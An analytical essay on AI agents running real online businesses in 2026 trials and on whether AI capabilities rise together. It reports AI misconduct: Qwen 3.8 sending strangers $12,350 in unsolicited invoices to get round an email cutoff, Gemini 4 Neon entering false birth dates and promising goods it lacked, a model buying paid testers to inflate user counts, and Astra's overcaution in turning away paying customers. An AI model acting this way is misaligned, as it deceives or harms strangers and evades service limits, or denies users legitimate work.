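All 15 businesses lost money. The table combines each business's result on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* with the revenue Faisal reports. The spending figures assume that each loss equals spending minus revenue.

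| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Revenue | $0 | $698 | $128 |
| Total spending | $447 | $1,711 | $1,410 |
| Average loss per business | $89 | $203 | $256 |
| Smallest loss | $18 | $95 | $130 |
| Largest loss | $254 | $503 | $311 |

Astra came first because the benchmark ranks models by average profit. Andon Labs says it won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy", but an agent that actually did nothing would have beaten it by $89 per business. Fable earned back the largest share of its spending, about 41 cents per dollar, compared with 9 cents for Neon and nothing for Astra.

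Fable earned most of its revenue from two businesses. Rescheck Desk sold builders four reports on whether their plans met energy codes, for a total of $316, and lost $134. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales worth $338 but lost the most of all 15 businesses, because it spent about $841 to get them. Another of Fable's ventures, Santa Picked Up, made four sales, and a translation service made one.

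Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. It refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf, and it asked for human help 21 times in a test that was supposed to involve none. It also interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Excessive helpfulness, a problem for Anthropic's shopkeeper, can't explain these failures. If training is to blame, it made Astra too cautious.

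Neon was the most independent of the three and completed tasks that the other models passed to a human. It also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, and it promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date because that would be "a false statement about identity". Despite these shortcuts, Neon sold only one item and lost the most money.

### Clicks and customers

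Every sale came through Google Ads. About 1.7 percent of clicks on Fable's ads led to a purchase, compared with a typical rate of about 4 percent for businesses run by people. Eleven sales at 1.7 percent implies about 650 clicks. At 4 percent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales, a difference too large to be due to chance.

Even then, 26 sales at Fable's average of about $63 would have brought in roughly $1,640, slightly less than it spent. The comparison is also unfair to Fable, because the human figure presumably includes established shops with reviews and returning customers, while Fable's shops were less than four days old.

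The reported losses leave out the cost of running the models. At the café, that cost was often as large as the day's revenue. For an online business with hardly any sales, it could exceed its revenue, so the 15 businesses probably lost well over the reported total of $2,742.

### Bottleneck Labs' smaller trials

Another company, Bottleneck Labs, ran two similar experiments in the summer of 2026. They were small, with one run per model, and the company has a commercial interest in attracting attention to them. It stresses lies and spam in its headlines and invites readers to subscribe in one of the posts. The experiments are still useful because they lacked some of Andon Labs' restrictions.

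Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes a 24-hour run in which the model took over a working iPhone app with 61 users and $350, and was told to grow the business as much as possible. The model made sensible changes to the code but had trouble advertising. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from setting up ads with Apple and Meta.

As the deadline approached, the model spent $99.50 on a campaign to recruit 50 paid testers, which would raise the user count, and encouraged them to buy the app. It changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. The app ended with 66 users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model, since it is far more than the cash spent.

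The setup caused some of this. One of the payment services was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested the service adequately. The model also didn't detect that its web browser had used up the computer's memory, which froze the run for three hours.

The second trial gave seven models $300 each and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The models sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Grok 4.5 collected the addresses of job seekers from an online forum and repeatedly offered to rewrite their résumés. When an email service cut off Qwen 3.8, the model sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. It had identified invoices as a way around its email limit. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and voided the invoices.

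Qwen pursued its goal consistently, but it reasoned that sending unsolicited invoices was a legitimate sales method and failed to account for the fact that people don't pay for things they didn't buy. Almost all of the other agents did not pursue their goals consistently and chose to sleep for most of the run, one for more than 40 hours without a break.

### Would people have made a profit?

All 15 online businesses lost money, but that alone is weak evidence that the models are worse than people at business, because nobody tested people with the same money, rules and time. A person with $1,000 and 77 hours might well have made a loss too, since most new businesses run by people lose money at first. The owner pays for a website, equipment and advertising before many customers have heard of the business.

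The marketing restrictions are a weaker excuse. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages, but the agents in Bottleneck Labs' second trial sent thousands of them and sold nothing. Those agents bought hardly any advertising, and their ads appeared only 76 times. The trials used different models, but together they suggest that the ban did little harm to Andon Labs' agents and that buying ads was the better method. The 24-hour rule probably mattered more, since it ruled out anything that takes longer to make or ship.

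The café is at least a partial answer to the objection about time. It has had seven months, and although many human owners would also need longer than that to make a profit, most would be worried by fewer than ten purchases a day.

Faisal reports Andon Labs' conclusion that frontier models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The evidence supports the first claim well for new businesses like these, though Anthropic's office shop made a profit with people doing the physical work. Showing that models are getting close would take more than one round of results, because a model that earns back 41 cents per dollar may be improving quickly or hardly at all. Andon Labs also has an incentive to be optimistic, because it runs Pion, the platform for autonomous companies on which the test took place.

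### What sight and memory don't supply

The three online sellers were among the best models available, and Astra had scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. None of the reported decisions looks like a misread screen or a forgotten order. We can't rule out such mistakes without the complete logs, but they are unlikely to explain why Astra turned customers away or why Fable spent $841 on two sales.

Some of the decisions were bad even given the information the agent already had. Astra, for example, could have accepted a paying customer without better records. Fable's choices are harder to criticize because it had to find out what people would buy, which it couldn't have learned from good vision or a complete record of the run.

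Agents have much longer to learn from their sales in simulations than in these real businesses. In Vending-Bench 2, GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 on average over a simulated year. Real customers also give slower and noisier feedback, which fits the theory that models do best where a program can quickly check their answers.

The online sellers had too few visitors to learn much. Suppose Fable rewrites a page and doubles the share of visitors who buy, from 1.7 to 3.4 percent. By a rough calculation, it would need about 1,400 visitors for each version to have a good chance of detecting even that large an improvement. It had about 650 in total, spread over five businesses.

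## How fast the failures closed, and whether abilities rose together

Within about 15 months, AI models overcame most of the failures that drew attention in 2025 and early 2026. The main exception was running real businesses open to strangers.

| Task | First publicized failure | First success | Months | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pokémon Red*, Claude | February 2025 | May 2026 | 15 | Model and harness |
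| ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles | March 2025 | By June 2026 (89.2 percent) | 15 at most | Model |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | March 2026 | September 2026 (99.9 percent) | 6 | Model and harness |
| Simulated vending machine | February 2025 | February 2025 (beat one person on average) | 0 | Nothing |
| Anthropic's office shop | April 2025 | October 2025 (weekly profits) | 6 | Model and harness |
| Real online businesses | Summer 2026 | None by December 5, 2026 | Still open | – |

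The office shop's interval starts at the end of the first trial. Anthropic published the results later, so counting from publication would make it even shorter.

Where both the model and the harness changed, the interval doesn't show which change mattered. For ARC-AGI-3, though, the rise in Standard-harness scores suggests that better models alone would have closed much of the gap.

### How the pass mark changes the interval

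The Pokémon failure lasted either 3 months or 15, depending on what counts as success. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished *Pokémon Blue* in May 2025, which is enough if any language model in any harness counts. Claude did not win in its own harness until May 2026. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* defends counting only a win by Claude in its own harness, because the other projects' harnesses gave their models much more help.

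Counting only wins without help added during the run gives an interval between the two. The prediction market *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* had this rule, and its creator refused to count Gemini's first win because the developer had added help with boulder puzzles partway through. Gemini's second run, with an unchanged harness, began in May 2025 and took about 17 days of playing time. By that rule, the failure probably lasted four or five months. If a model must finish as fast as an average person, the failure was still open in June 2026, because Claude Fable 5 needed about 50 hours for a game that takes an average person 30.

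Other rows depend just as much on how success is defined. On the simulated vending machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the one human player from the start, but no model has come close to the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a good strategy could earn in the longer version. ARC-AGI-2 took about 20 months if success means scoring 85 percent under the contest's rules. ARC-AGI-3 is still unsolved if a model has to use the Standard harness, where the best score in November was 81.2 percent.

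### What forecasters expected

Early forecasters expected Claude to beat Pokémon much sooner than it did. The forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) in March 2025. The first median forecast was July 13, 2025, about ten months too early, and forecasters gave only a 4.9 percent chance that Claude would not finish by the end of the year. Metaculus later moved its estimate past that date. The first forecast came from only five people and the later one from eight, so neither is a good measure of expert opinion.

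Traders did better at predicting whether any model would win. At one point, those in the market with the rule against help gave an 85 percent chance that a model would finish a Pokémon game in 2025, and several did. But traders underestimated Claude's rivals. In *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, they once put the chance at 41 percent, and the market resolved as yes. Forecasters seem to have judged the general pace fairly well, but not how much a more helpful harness would speed up the other models.

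By contrast, forecasts made in 2026 were about right or predicted slower progress than occurred. One participant recalls that by February, forecasters on a new Metaculus question mostly expected Claude to win in May or June. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports its author's January forecast of about an 80 percent chance that a model would play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. It counts this as achieved by August, and judges that AI was reaching milestones in general 30 to 50 percent faster than predicted. ARC Prize also underestimated progress when it expected people to remain more efficient than AI at its games.

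The January forecasts also covered practical tasks, where progress was slower. The author had given an 80 percent chance that an AI could organize a child's birthday party, but couldn't tell in August whether one had. Organizing a wedding for 100 guests, which had a 20 percent chance, was clearly still out of reach. Planned Obsolescence warns that the milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make tasks easier for AI.

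### Does rapid progress show that the failures were never fundamental?

Better versions of the same kind of language model stopped failing on ARC-AGI-3 within six months, so ordinary development must have been able to provide whatever was missing. If the models' design had ruled out an ability they needed, such as working out an unfamiliar game, the better versions should have kept failing.

This argument is strong if a "fundamental" failure is one that current methods can't fix, but much weaker if it means that the models of 2025 lacked an ability. A child who can't read at four but reads well at six still lacked the ability at four. The argument is also based only on how many months passed, and six months of AI development can involve a great deal of money and computing.

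One objection is that a publicized failure becomes a training target. Chollet and colleagues report that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries to the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest. AI companies also had a reason to improve on tests the press used to compare them. Gemini evidently knew the puzzles' color code.

If companies had mostly trained models for particular tests, the models should still be uneven on others, and some were. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists a score of 91 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 36 percent on Mystery Game Puzzles. Another model has since scored 90 percent on those puzzles, so at least one model has closed that gap too. The scores don't show whether training on similar puzzles was the reason.

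The usual reply is that models can't memorize games they have never seen. *Gap between human frontier models*, a personal blog, points out that ARC-AGI-3 has public, semi-private and fully private games, which makes its scores harder to exploit. The hidden games rule out memorized solutions if they haven't leaked, but models could still have practiced on similar games. A model that has learned from such practice to work out new rules has still gained a real skill, even if it doesn't extend to running a shop.

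How the models played the games also suggests more than recall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 came up with its own equations for reflections, and that ARC Prize credited its lead to stronger logical reasoning. Researchers could test the objection more directly by writing new games in secret and giving them to old and new models. If the new models were as far ahead on those games as on the published test, training for that test would explain little of their progress.

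Another objection is that researchers retire tests once models solve them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites a study in which nearly half of 60 benchmarks, or standard tests, no longer separated the best models from one another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* suggests that tests on which top models do badly may get the most attention. If so, the best-known tests at any moment make models look more uneven than they are. But a list of closed failures, like the table above, has the opposite bias, because it favors tasks with a clear pass mark and so makes progress look broader than it is.

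Researchers can also always build a new test that models fail, as ARC Prize did with its games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributed the low scores to the games removing the models' biggest advantages. A critic could argue that the underlying weakness never went away and that each new test exposes it again.

But each ARC test has lasted a shorter time than the one before. The first lasted about five years, from 2019 until o3's high scores in December 2024, the second at most 15 months and the third six months. Three tests with different pass marks are weak evidence of a trend, but if they had all exposed the same weakness and models hadn't improved on it, the third should have lasted about as long as the first. There are also tests that most people fail and models pass, such as graduate science exams, and nobody concludes from those that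 people lack general intelligence.

The unprofitable businesses are harder to dismiss as an artificial test, because people do run cafés and online shops. They also fit the training-target objection fairly well, because a company can generate thousands of practice games but not real customers.

### Do scores on different tests rise together?

Models that are better at science questions also tend to be better at games and office work, as we would expect if one general ability lies behind all these tasks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compared how pairs of tests rank the same models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.73, or 0.68 when the two tests were of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding.

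Researchers use factor analysis to find the smallest number of hidden scores, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between tests. They start with a grid of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each test. A test's loading on a factor is its correlation with that factor.

Suppose a science test has a loading of 0.9 on a single factor and a game has a loading of 0.8 on the same factor. If the two have nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. The factor explains 81 percent of the variation in the science scores (0.9 squared) and 64 percent in the game scores (0.8 squared), an average of 72.5 percent.

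A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation. The two methods' percentages are only roughly comparable, but every study below found one dominant dimension. Ilić and Gignac (2023) used factor analysis in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used principal components, as did Epoch AI and Zhu for the figures given here.

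| Study | Data | Variation explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 65.6 percent |
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | 90 percent |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 tests | 79.4 percent |
| Epoch AI | Tests from 2023 onward, models with at least 8 scores | About 50 percent |

In people, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50 percent of the variation in test scores. The higher figures for models partly reflect the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac included no spatial tests, which they accept may have inflated their figure. Epoch AI's broader collection, which includes video and computer use, gave the lowest figure for models.

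The choice of tests can also affect the number of factors. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, which it identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test collections that cover too few kinds of ability.

Game scores also fit the general pattern. *BALROG*, the set of games that models sometimes played worse when given pictures, had almost the same weight in the main component of Epoch AI's analysis as GPQA Diamond (0.27 and 0.30). Scores on simulated paid work followed the rest too. Zhu predicted models' results on each of four such tests from their average on the other 11 tests, and the predictions explained 77 percent of the variation. But these tests had defined tasks and scores, unlike a business that has to find customers.

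### Epoch AI's single scale

Epoch AI uses this pattern to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index now combines 41 benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Each model has a capability, C, and each test has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases:

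expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50 percent, and one whose capability is one unit higher should score about 88 percent if the slope is 2. A computer program finds the values that best fit the known scores, so the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. For tests with more than 40 scores, their formula explained 81 percent of the variation on average. Claude models did better than it predicted on a coding test and worse on a test that uses images, while Gemini models did the reverse.

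### What the common factor leaves out

Epoch AI found a similar pattern in the second-largest component of its data, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it, mostly Claude models, were relatively good at working as agents and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The component was only borderline significant, but it matches Claude's early trouble with the *Pokémon* screen.

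*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It then tested ten models on adapted psychological tests. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can't contain one. The models received a full record of their moves, so they didn't need to remember them, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. Adding text to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.631 to 0.989 out of 1, although the text contained no new information about the game. A model can therefore rank high on a general factor and still have a specific weakness in reading pictures.

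The evidence is thin for Krakauer's argument that the general factor hides growing specialization. On four tests, the main component's share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024, but the second group contained only four models. Krakauer also removed the main component from five tests, and the remaining scores were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. Arithmetic alone would produce nearly this result, because removing the common component from five tests of about equal weight leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero. If one remainder is high, the others must be lower on average. With equal variation in each, the average correlation would be −0.25.

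### Why correlation doesn't prove a single ability

Scores can rise together without a common ability. If a company has separate teams for coding, vision and games, and each team raises its own score by 10 points in every release, the scores would be perfectly correlated across releases even if the three skills had nothing in common. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" world, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability improves everything, but benchmark scores would look about the same.

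Release date contributes to the correlations, since newer models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend, the main component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. In a separate factor analysis, Zhu found that adjusting for date lowered the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the sample was too small to be sure that the share fell at all. A dominant dimension remained in both studies, so release date doesn't fully explain the correlations.

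Model size is another likely reason that abilities rose together. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. This doesn't settle whether there is a single ability, because a larger network might improve one general ability or have room for many separate ones.

Studies that compare only models also can't detect a weakness they all share. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, all the leading models scored close to zero, so there was almost no variation for a factor to explain. So the failures of 2025 are compatible with a general factor, even if every model lacked the same ability.

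Adding people to the comparison can reveal such a weakness. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) did so, one scale no longer worked. Most people do very well on ARC's grid puzzles and little better than guessing on hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. The researchers therefore used four scales and put the ARC puzzles and the science questions on different ones. In most of their runs, the best models as of August 2026 ranked above the average person on the puzzle scale but below human experts. These rankings are uncertain because the researchers had only 6 percent of the possible scores, and four of their ten runs placed people differently.

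Epoch AI suggests testing the "deep" view with an unusual benchmark that models haven't trained for. *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, is fairly close to that. Its scores correlated at 0.62 with a test of general knowledge and 0.55 with a test of reasoning by analogy, so creativity rose with the other abilities, but far from perfectly. These figures compare models that differ in size, date and training, so a stronger test would train copies of one model only on unfamiliar games and measure whether they also became better at science questions and running a shop.
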